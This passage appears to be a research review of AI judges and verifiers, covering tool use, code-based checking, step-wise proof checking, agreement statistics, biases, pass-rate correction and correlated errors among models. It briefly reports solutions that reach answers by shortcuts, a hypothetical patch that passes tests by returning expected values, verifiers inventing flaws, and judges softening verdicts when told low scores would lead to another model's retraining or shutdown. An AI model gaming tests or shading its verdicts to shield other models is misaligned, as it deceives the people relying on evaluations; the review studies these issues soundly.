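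Results on mathematics were mixed. ArenaHard without tools beat every tool-using version on one set of problems and lost on another. On simple programming tasks, which GPT-4-class judges already got right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, possibly because running code introduced new errors. Findeis and colleagues also read 30 cases the system got wrong. In nine it had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong with or without tools.

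The models are old, so the exact figures will have changed. A more lasting limitation is that nothing in the system checks how the judge interprets the search results. If a page is wrong or the judge misreads it, the verdict will rest on a false claim that appears to have a source.

### Reading the state of the software

When a judge evaluates a computer-use agent, which operates software by clicking and typing, the screen may not show what the agent did. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with code that checks each result directly, for instance by reading a saved spreadsheet or a browser's database. The paper compared this code with a model judge on 120 completed tasks that people had also graded. The judge read the agent's actions, picked out the relevant screenshots and could ask for more.

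The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model agreed with it on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual requirements, where the code agreed 97.3% of the time and the model 92.2%. A task has about seven requirements on average, and a mistake on any of them can change the verdict on the whole task.

Many of the model's mistakes involved details that are tiny on screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of neighbouring cells, an error that is obvious in the file even though the screenshot looks nearly right. In developer tools, the deciding evidence had often scrolled out of view.

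The comparison favours code in one respect, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check, such as those where an arrow in a diagram had to connect two particular boxes. A judge that can look at the picture may be better for those tasks. Their result supports using code wherever the requirement is stored as data, and a model for the rest.

### Checking the checker

Code that checks other work can have bugs. Before the comparison, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had both the checking code and a model grade the results. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The checking code was at fault in 76 of these, and an automated repair process fixed 68 of those 76.

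The repairs raised the code's agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1% on the 120 graded tasks. Before the repairs, the code was only about six points ahead of the model judge, so much of its advantage came from debugging. The model judge was less accurate overall, but it helped with debugging because its disagreements with the code showed where to look. This method can't find errors that the code and the model share.

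*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and a verifier that looks for flaws in them. If training rewards the verifier only for the right verdict, it can correctly reject a faulty proof while describing flaws that don't exist. Meta-verification adds a second check, which tests whether the reported flaws are real. According to the paper, this removed most of the invented flaws.

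Checking a report is easier than checking a whole proof because the report identifies where to look. If a verifier reports that the averaging function crashes on an empty list, the meta-verifier has one case to examine. But checking the report won't reveal flaws the verifier missed, because they aren't in it. The project later used large amounts of automated checking, with no human annotation, to label harder proofs, and trained the verifier on those labels. Any mistake shared by all the checks would have entered the training data.

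### Checking an argument step by step

When nothing can be run or looked up, the judge has to assess the reasoning itself. Checking one step at a time has its own problems, even if it seems safer than judging the whole argument at once. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, tested three existing methods on models' reasoning about code and found that they often did little better than chance. Of 1,069 wrong assessments, 709 passed faulty reasoning and 360 failed sound reasoning.

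One cause was that the methods accepted plausible claims about a software library without consulting its documentation. Another was that one method graded the reasoning against a reference answer it had written itself, so the two agreed when both contained the same mistake. When this led to a wrong assessment, the method had passed faulty reasoning 97.3% of the time. A reference answer is therefore useful only if the judge gets it from another source.

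The methods also combined their step scores badly. Suppose an argument has ten steps, nine of them sound (scored 1) and one fatally wrong (scored 0). The average is 0.9, a high score for an argument that fails. Taking the lowest score gives 0, which is right here, but a single misjudged step could then make a correct argument score 0 too. Li and colleagues found both kinds of failure. GPT-5.2 made most of the diagnoses, though people reviewed a sample of 65 and found 61 of them valid.

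Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to make each step easier to judge by changing how the argument is written. Their system has a model rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what is known so far and what remains to be found. Every move to a new state needs one of three justifications: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The rule for accepting a step is

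$$\text{changes from } S_{i-1} \text{ to } S_i \;\subseteq\; \text{changes that } e_i \text{ permits}$$

*S<sub>i−1</sub>* and *S<sub>i</sub>* are the states before and after the step, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the evidence offered for it, and ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. What the evidence permits depends on its type, the earlier state and the problem. A step fails if it changes anything the evidence doesn't permit, even if the new state is true.

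In the averaging function, a solver divides the total by *n*, the number of entries, which looks harmless in ordinary prose. Theoria's rule permits this division only if an earlier state includes the fact that *n* isn't zero, and that fact needs its own justification. If the project's documentation guarantees a non-empty list, the solver can cite it. Otherwise, the judge can see that the justification is missing.

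Separate model judges examine the steps, with different instructions for each type of justification. A filter discards pedantic objections, and the solver gets a limited number of attempts to repair its argument. The system then certifies the answer or declines to.

### How well Theoria's certificates hold up

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. It certified 105 answers, a coverage of 56.8%, and 96 of those matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% confidence interval 84.5% to 95.4%). The solver, which could search the web, was right on 83.8% of all the questions. Theoria declined to certify the other 80 answers, although 58 of them were correct.

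Much simpler judges did just as well by this measure. When Claude Opus and a GPT-5.5 model each gave every answer a single confidence score, 97 of Claude Opus's 105 most confident choices were right, as were 98 of the GPT-5.5 model's. When Claude Opus could decide when to abstain, it certified 148 answers, of which 134 were right. That is 38 more right answers and five more wrong ones than Theoria certified, and most users would probably prefer that result.

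The stronger evidence for the step format comes from proofs with planted errors. The same model, GPT-5.5, caught 90 of 95 errors when it judged steps in Theoria's format and 79 when it judged each proof as a whole (p = 0.0017). Nine of the 11 additional errors it caught with the format were hidden premises (29 of 32, compared with 20 without it), and the other two were invented citations. It did equally well either way on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, because those errors are just as visible in prose. Nobody has yet tested the format against a model trained to fool it.

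Nine certified answers differed from the answer key. Saldivar and Slivinski put each dispute to four model judges, two GPT models and two Claude models, to find out which answer was right. The judges voted once with the answers labelled A and B, and once knowing which was Theoria's. They could also call the question ambiguous, and a ruling required three votes.

- Two disputes went to Theoria in both rounds.
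- One went to the answer key in both rounds.
- Six had no consistent winner, and in one of those all four judges called the question ambiguous both times.

In one of the six cases, Theoria's answer won three votes when the judges didn't know whose it was and only one when they did. Saldivar and Slivinski describe the labels' overall effect as minimal, but that case is a reason to hide from judges who wrote each answer.

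They also report a "favourable" precision of 100%, which counts all nine disputed answers as defensible. That is too generous, since their panel sided with the key on one of them. Crediting only the two clear wins gives 98 out of 105, or 93.3%, and crediting everything except the clear loss gives 99%. Six of the nine disputes remain unresolved, and narrowing the range much would require experts in each subject.

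### Right answers from the wrong method

Another weakness of comparing an answer with a key is that a right answer gets full marks however the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied solutions that reach the right answer by searching, guessing or extrapolating from a few cases, instead of using the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The intended solution uses number theory, but the model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched.

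Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam problems. Among answers marked correct, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. The share was at most 28.8% for the other ten models.

A panel of up to three models identified the shortcuts, and its verdicts matched human experts' about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but that doesn't follow for every group, because at those error rates false flags would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions are really shortcuts. The panel flagged only 2.2% of easy solutions, so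 its false-flag rate must be lower there. The rise in shortcuts with difficulty is probably real, though the exact rates are uncertain.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When three strong models were told to avoid shortcuts and allowed to give up, their accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to as low as 33.3%. Their accuracy counting only legitimate solutions fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so shortcuts had accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

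How much this matters depends on the purpose of the verdict. The six primes are correct, as anyone can confirm by multiplying them, so an arbiter ruling on that answer has no reason to reject it. But someone using the score to estimate how well the model understands number theory would be misled. A shortcut is more dangerous when the check covers only part of the claim. For example, a patch that just returns the values expected by the project's tests would pass all of them and fail on other data.

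### What remains after a formal proof

A formal proof avoids most of these problems because a small program, the proof checker, verifies that every step follows from the rules. Proof languages such as Lean don't allow hidden premises or invented citations. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Saldivar and Slivinski make the same point about their own system, where a solution based on misreading "at most" as "at least" may pass every later step.

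Lean's standard mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which keeps many proofs short. So one can prove in Lean that the average of every list, including the empty one, is its total divided by its length. The proof is correct, but the Python averaging function still crashes on an empty list because Python raises an error when dividing by zero. If Model A offered this proof in the patch dispute, the arbiter could accept every line of it and still have to rule for Model B.

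Mathematicians reduce this risk by testing their definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gives a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the points where a function called zeta equals zero lie on one line, except for a known series at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A formal version has to exclude exactly that series. If it excluded more, a checker could accept a proof of something weaker than the hypothesis.

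Loeffler and Stoll also used their formal theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a result about prime numbers. A wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that proof, so the proof is evidence that the definitions are correct. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement and decide whether it is the right one, but a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

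## How judges are tested and where they are biased

Developers test AI judges on answers that already have labels, because nobody can verify a judge by inspecting it, as people can with a proof checker's small set of rules. The labels come from a majority vote among readers, from experts, or from something verifiable, such as an answer key or a test suite.

Each kind of label measures something different. For two versions of the averaging patch, a vote among readers would show which one people prefer, and an expert's label would show what a careful engineer concludes from reading the code. Only running the function on an empty list would show whether it crashes. A judge could agree with both the readers and the expert and still be wrong about the crash.

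### Agreement beyond chance

When the labels come from people, the simplest measure is how often the judge and a person agree. This overrates the judge if one label is much more common than the other, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement. *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

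Suppose an engineer accepts 80 of 100 patches and a judge accepts 88. Both accept the same 76 and reject the same 8, so they agree on 84%. If their labels were unrelated, both would accept 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% of patches and both would reject 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%, so chance agreement is 72.8%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that accepted every patch would agree with the engineer 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

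Correlation, another common measure, can be high even when a judge is consistently too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores rise and fall with theirs, so the correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

A finer scale doesn't necessarily make a judge more precise. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers out of 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's ten grades distinguished only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

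### Why human disagreement sets a ceiling

Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers. Judges and annotators both scored answers 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with a reference. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had an average kappa of 0.813 with the annotators.

Agreement with people can't show that this judge is better than the experts. Suppose half the answers in a set are correct and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of the set. Two annotators then agree on 82% of answers, for a kappa of 0.64. A perfect judge agrees with each annotator on only 90%, for a kappa of 0.80, because every annotator mistake counts against it. A judge that made the same mistakes as the annotators could score higher than the perfect one.

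Taking a majority vote raises this ceiling. If three such annotators make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with it that often.

Han and colleagues call Mixtral and three other judges "super-consistent" because their agreement with the annotators was unusually high. They acknowledge that such a judge may be more reliable or may oversimplify hard cases. The cutoff for the category is also shaky, because it depends on how much kappa varied among just three pairs of annotators. Mixtral had also written some of the answers under test, and judges can favour work from their own model family. The ranking is probably a poor measure of general ability, since GPT-5's chat version correlated less well with the annotators (0.809) than the much older Llama 3 70B did (0.880).

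People agree with each other less on open-ended questions, which lowers the agreement a judge can be expected to reach. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people and six models compare 120 pairs of answers. After excluding one person who agreed less with the rest, they measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a side. Each remaining person scored between 0.30 and 0.41 against the other four, and the best model scored 0.32 against all five. Most of the human disagreements were over whether to call a tie. A low kappa on a task like this may mean that the questions have no single right answer, so it doesn't by itself show that a judge is bad.

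### Scoring judges against an answer key

Answer keys avoid the problem of human disagreement. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. The judges had to say whether each solution was correct, and a program determined the right verdict by extracting the solution's final answer and comparing it with the key. The best judge, Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of 64,824 verdicts, followed by Qwen3-14B at 89.51%.

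For the top three judges, 60–65% of the errors were false accepts. Because wrong answers are usually the minority, these judges could accept a much larger share of wrong solutions than they reject of correct ones. If 80 of every 100 solutions were correct (an invented figure), a judge with 89.55% accuracy would make about 6.5 false accepts and 4 false rejects. It would therefore accept about a third of the wrong solutions and reject about 5% of the correct ones.

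*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, therefore reports accuracy separately for real successes and real failures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. If the engineer's labels are right, the patch judge has accuracies of 95% and 40%, so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%.

*SLMJury* tested judges on an easy version of the job, in which they could see the reference answer, so it is surprising that they got only about 80% right on HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low score to the common sense these questions require. But several of the strongest judges scored within half a point of one another, which could also happen if the program that labelled the solutions got a fixed share of them wrong. For example, if the program failed to find a correct final answer, it would mark the solution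 wrong, and a judge that rightly accepted it would be recorded as making a false accept.

Which judge ranks best also depends on what the judges are tested against. Phi-4 came first on correctness and on matching human scores for summaries. It fell to ninth at matching the scores that two much larger models gave to chatbot conversations, where Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model trained to reason at length, came first. That test had only 80 conversations, so the exact order is uncertain. Of the 13 judges tested both with and without longer reasoning, 8 were more accurate on general questions when they reasoned first, but 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they gave a verdict of at most ten tokens.

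### Current standings

JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 are two widely used tests of judges. JudgeBench contains pairs of right and wrong answers, while in RewardBench 2 the judge picks the best of several answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) uses new prompts collected from people rather than prompts from other tests. It reports that scores correlate strongly with how useful a judge is for choosing among answers or providing rewards in training.

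*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an October comparison, gives these results:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 61.1% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Choosing by length alone | 22.3% | 46.7% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model trained to score answers without writing out its reasons, beat a general-purpose model four times its size on both tests. The comparison included no frontier models, so it doesn't show the best current scores.

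These scores depend on the test format. When the same comparison split RewardBench 2 into pairs, Skywork's score rose from 87.6% to 95.0%, though random choice also rises to 50% in that format. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B scored barely higher than Qwen3-8B and only about 11 points above chance. An arbiter judges contradictory answers, so its task is closer to JudgeBench's than to choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies.

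### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers usually test for it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs this way. It picks the same answer both times for 70 pairs, whichever answer came first for 24, and whichever came second for 6. Its position consistency is 70%, and the 24–6 split shows that it favours the first answer, whereas a 15–15 split would look more like random inconsistency.

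Casu and colleagues also asked the same question twice to separate bias from inconsistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 116 of 438 pairs, so swapping the answers would have reversed many verdicts even without position bias. Across nine bias tests, it gave the same verdict 80.7% of the time when asked again with the same input and passed 74.2% of the time when the input changed. DiffusionGemma, the most stable judge, scored 96.9% and 87.9%, so the changes themselves caused a larger share of its failures. All of these judges ran with some randomness, which makes their verdicts less repeatable than they would be with fixed output.

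On average, the six judges kept at least 82% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Training a model specifically to judge doesn't reliably remove position bias. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that most of the specialised judges in its comparison still had it.

The standard remedy for position bias is to run the judge in both orders and keep the verdict only if it picks the same answer both times. Otherwise, the result counts as a tie or as no verdict. When the judge gives scores, people usually average the two runs, as Han and colleagues did. This doubles the number of judge runs and removes the advantage of going first, but it doesn't make the judge accurate. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce only ties, and one that misreads a patch the same way in both runs will give the same wrong verdict twice.

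### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. For example, Model A might win by adding three paragraphs that repeat that its patch is safe, without giving new evidence. Researchers measure the bias by padding an answer without improving it and counting how many verdicts change. Casu and colleagues found that the six judges kept at least 82% of their verdicts on average in this test too.

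The common statistical remedy for length bias estimates how much length affects the judge's verdicts and subtracts that effect. This works only if length is unrelated to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the adjustment helped on LLMBar, a set of human-labelled comparisons where length was misleading, but hurt on SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores. On Nectar, a set of prompts with seven answers each, the share of the top two answers that the method recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after the adjustment. Nectar's labels came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail, so this drop may partly reflect a bias shared by the judge and the labels.

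Anyone using the adjustment should therefore check on labelled examples whether longer answers are better. A simpler option in a factual dispute is for the arbiter to restate each side's claim and evidence in a fixed format, which keeps the padding out of the final comparison.

Casu and colleagues found biases larger than the best-known ones, position and length. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone left only about 72% of judges' verdicts unchanged, and adding a fabricated citation left 71% unchanged. Surprisingly, in 89% of the reversals the fake citation caused, the judge moved away from the answer that contained it.

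### Correcting a measured pass rate

Even a judge without these biases makes mistakes, and they distort any pass rate that it reports. Two numbers describe the distortion. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will accept

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

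The first term counts the correct answers that it accepts and the second counts its false accepts. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and an observed rate of 62%, the true rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%.

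The raw figure is only two points off here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. They wouldn't for a weaker or stronger model. If 20% of answers were correct, this judge would mark 34% as correct, and if 90% were correct, it would mark 83%. A real gain of 10 points would also show up as only 7.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled answers, then calculate how uncertain the corrected rate is. With 100 labelled correct answers, 100 labelled wrong ones and 1,000 new verdicts, their approximate formula gives a corrected rate of 60% in the example, give or take 8 points. Even unlimited verdicts would narrow the margin only to about 7 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

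Having people label 200 randomly chosen test answers, without using the judge, would also give a margin of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On human preferences between chatbot answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction is most useful when the labels can be reused over many tests. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, shows that carefully choosing which answers to label can also give a better estimate of how well a judge agrees with people from the same number of labels.

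### What the correction assumes

The formula assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge does better than guessing, and that its sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. The share of correct answers can differ between the two sets, so people can build a labelled set with many failures and still use it to correct results for a model that rarely fails.

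*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The paper acknowledges that the correction depends on those rates being constant across the whole set.

That assumption is most likely to fail when the judge is used to compare models. Suppose the judge in the example has a specificity of 0.8 on Model A's answers but only 0.6 on Model B's, because B's mistakes are more convincing. If B is right 55% of the time, the judge will accept 67.5% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the rates measured on A gives 68%, so B appears to beat A's 60% when it is less accurate.

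*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in real data that reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers for another's produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge was scored by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 and 0.53.

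Low values are a problem in themselves because the correction divides by this quantity. At 0.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting them before relying on a corrected comparison. This is sensible, but it requires much of the labelling that the shared correction was meant to save.

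### How many labels a judge can save

In a different method, prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the test itself. The method then corrects the judge's pass rate on the rest of the test by the average gap between their labels and the judge's verdicts. It gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so in theory the judge never makes the estimate worse. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method using the same kind of data can do better for yes-or-no verdicts.

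They also show how much such a judge can save. Even with unlimited verdicts, it multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as the MCC. The patch judge, with an MCC of 0.43, would make 100 labels worth about 123. Doubling their value takes an MCC of about 0.71.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels needed. More precisely, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. This is because a strong model makes few mistakes and such a judge makes at least as many, so the judge's verdicts are a poor guide to where the model went wrong.

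A judge that agrees closely with the truth is still subject to the limit. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 95% of the time but saves no labels.

Using a weaker model's verdicts without correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets those 80 plus 10 more. Each extra right answer is marked wrong because it differs from the judge's, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B answered more questions correctly.

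In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found the savings in labels were often well below the limit. With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when a leading model graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express partial confidence helped a little. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

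The limit doesn't apply where judging is easier than solving. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by at most four, instead of two. Running code or consulting a source can give even a weaker model that advantage as a judge. The limit also applies only to measuring a model's average score. A judge can still settle a single dispute by finding the one input that makes a patch crash.

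## Whether the judge's errors are independent

An arbiter can go wrong on the same cases as the models it judges even if it wrote none of the answers, comes from a different developer or model family, and has no stake in the outcome. People may call an arbiter independent for any of these three reasons. But if it overlooks the same things as the model that wrote a patch, it is unlikely to find an input that makes the patch fail.

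Accuracy depends most on whether the arbiter errs on different cases from the models it judges. In the earlier example, two models make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, with A 80% accurate and B 70%. Suppose the arbiter would also get 80% right on its own. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, it picks the right side in 80% of their disagreements, and overall accuracy rises to 86.4%. If it gets exactly the same questions wrong as A, it picks A's answer every time, and accuracy stays at 80%, the same as using A alone.

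There is little research on how stakes affect a judge's verdicts, and much more on authorship, model family and shared mistakes. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that three judge models tended to soften their verdicts when told that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining or shutdown, although the judges had nothing at stake themselves.

### When a judge rates its own answers

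Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a judge's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding names, which helps against bias from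 reputation, does little to stop judges favouring their own answers.

The study shows that changing the judge changes the ranking, but it doesn't show which judge is right, because these rankings have no answer key. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it would rate highly, so its ranking could reflect a consistent standard for good medical advice that the other seven models don't share.

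Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how strongly a judge favoured its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. If the judge favours both poor answers equally, its preference doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 35.2%. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own 65.4% and the others about 42.1%, so some of its preference depended on authorship. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the judges' preference for other models' wrong answers. Most of the measured self-preference came from judges that couldn't tell good answers from bad ones on questions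 they had got wrong themselves.

The finding by Ansari and colleagues may still be right. Roytburg and colleagues tested older models, and their control removed less of the effect on open-ended tasks than on mathematics, so current judges may well have a real bias on questions like the doctors'. Keeping the arbiter from writing an answer removes that bias, but it doesn't help the arbiter recognise mistakes it would have made itself.

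### Families and similar models

A judge can also favour answers from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families of older open-weight models, with no judge rating its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges.

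Measuring a judge's bias toward its own model family requires comparing its votes with those of other families' judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other families' judges gave them 54.4%. Yi's answers were weaker, with 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias is 7.6 points in both cases, although the judges' own votes alone would suggest a large bias for Qwen and none for Yi.

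Familiar wording may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges found such text easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models directly, regardless of which companies built them. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa. It compares how often two models choose the same option with how often independent models of the same accuracy would do so.

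Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on the right option 49% of the time and on the same wrong one 3% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

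Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

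Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, using another company's model as the arbiter will protect less against shared errors as models improve. The researchers note that they found correlations and didn't test what causes them.

### Different models, same wrong answers

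The largest study of this problem, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

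Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and another model gets 60 right, 55 of them among the judge's 80. Both are then wrong on 15 questions. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, as expected by chance, the judge marks 55 + 5 = 60 answers correct, which happens to be the other model's true score. If they match 60% of the time, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 correct, with the four extra marks coming from shared mistakes.

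Real judges followed this pattern. They overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate models, as in the earlier example of a judge whose answers serve as the answer key. A judge that reads the other model's reasoning might change its answer, so this experiment may overstate the problem for an arbiter that reads arguments or runs checks.

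### Nine judges worth about two votes

A common response to unreliable judges is to take a majority vote from a panel. This works very well if the judges are better than chance and make independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how close a real panel comes to this ideal, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

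The main test, MNLI, gave each judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judge had to say whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, φ, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average was 0.391. For a panel of *k* judges, the number of effective votes is

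$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

Averaging nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 reduces random error about as much as averaging 2.18 independent judges. Five such judges are equivalent to about 1.95 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on another set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a task of choosing the more plausible hypothesis (AlphaNLI), and paired answers from RewardBench.

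| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

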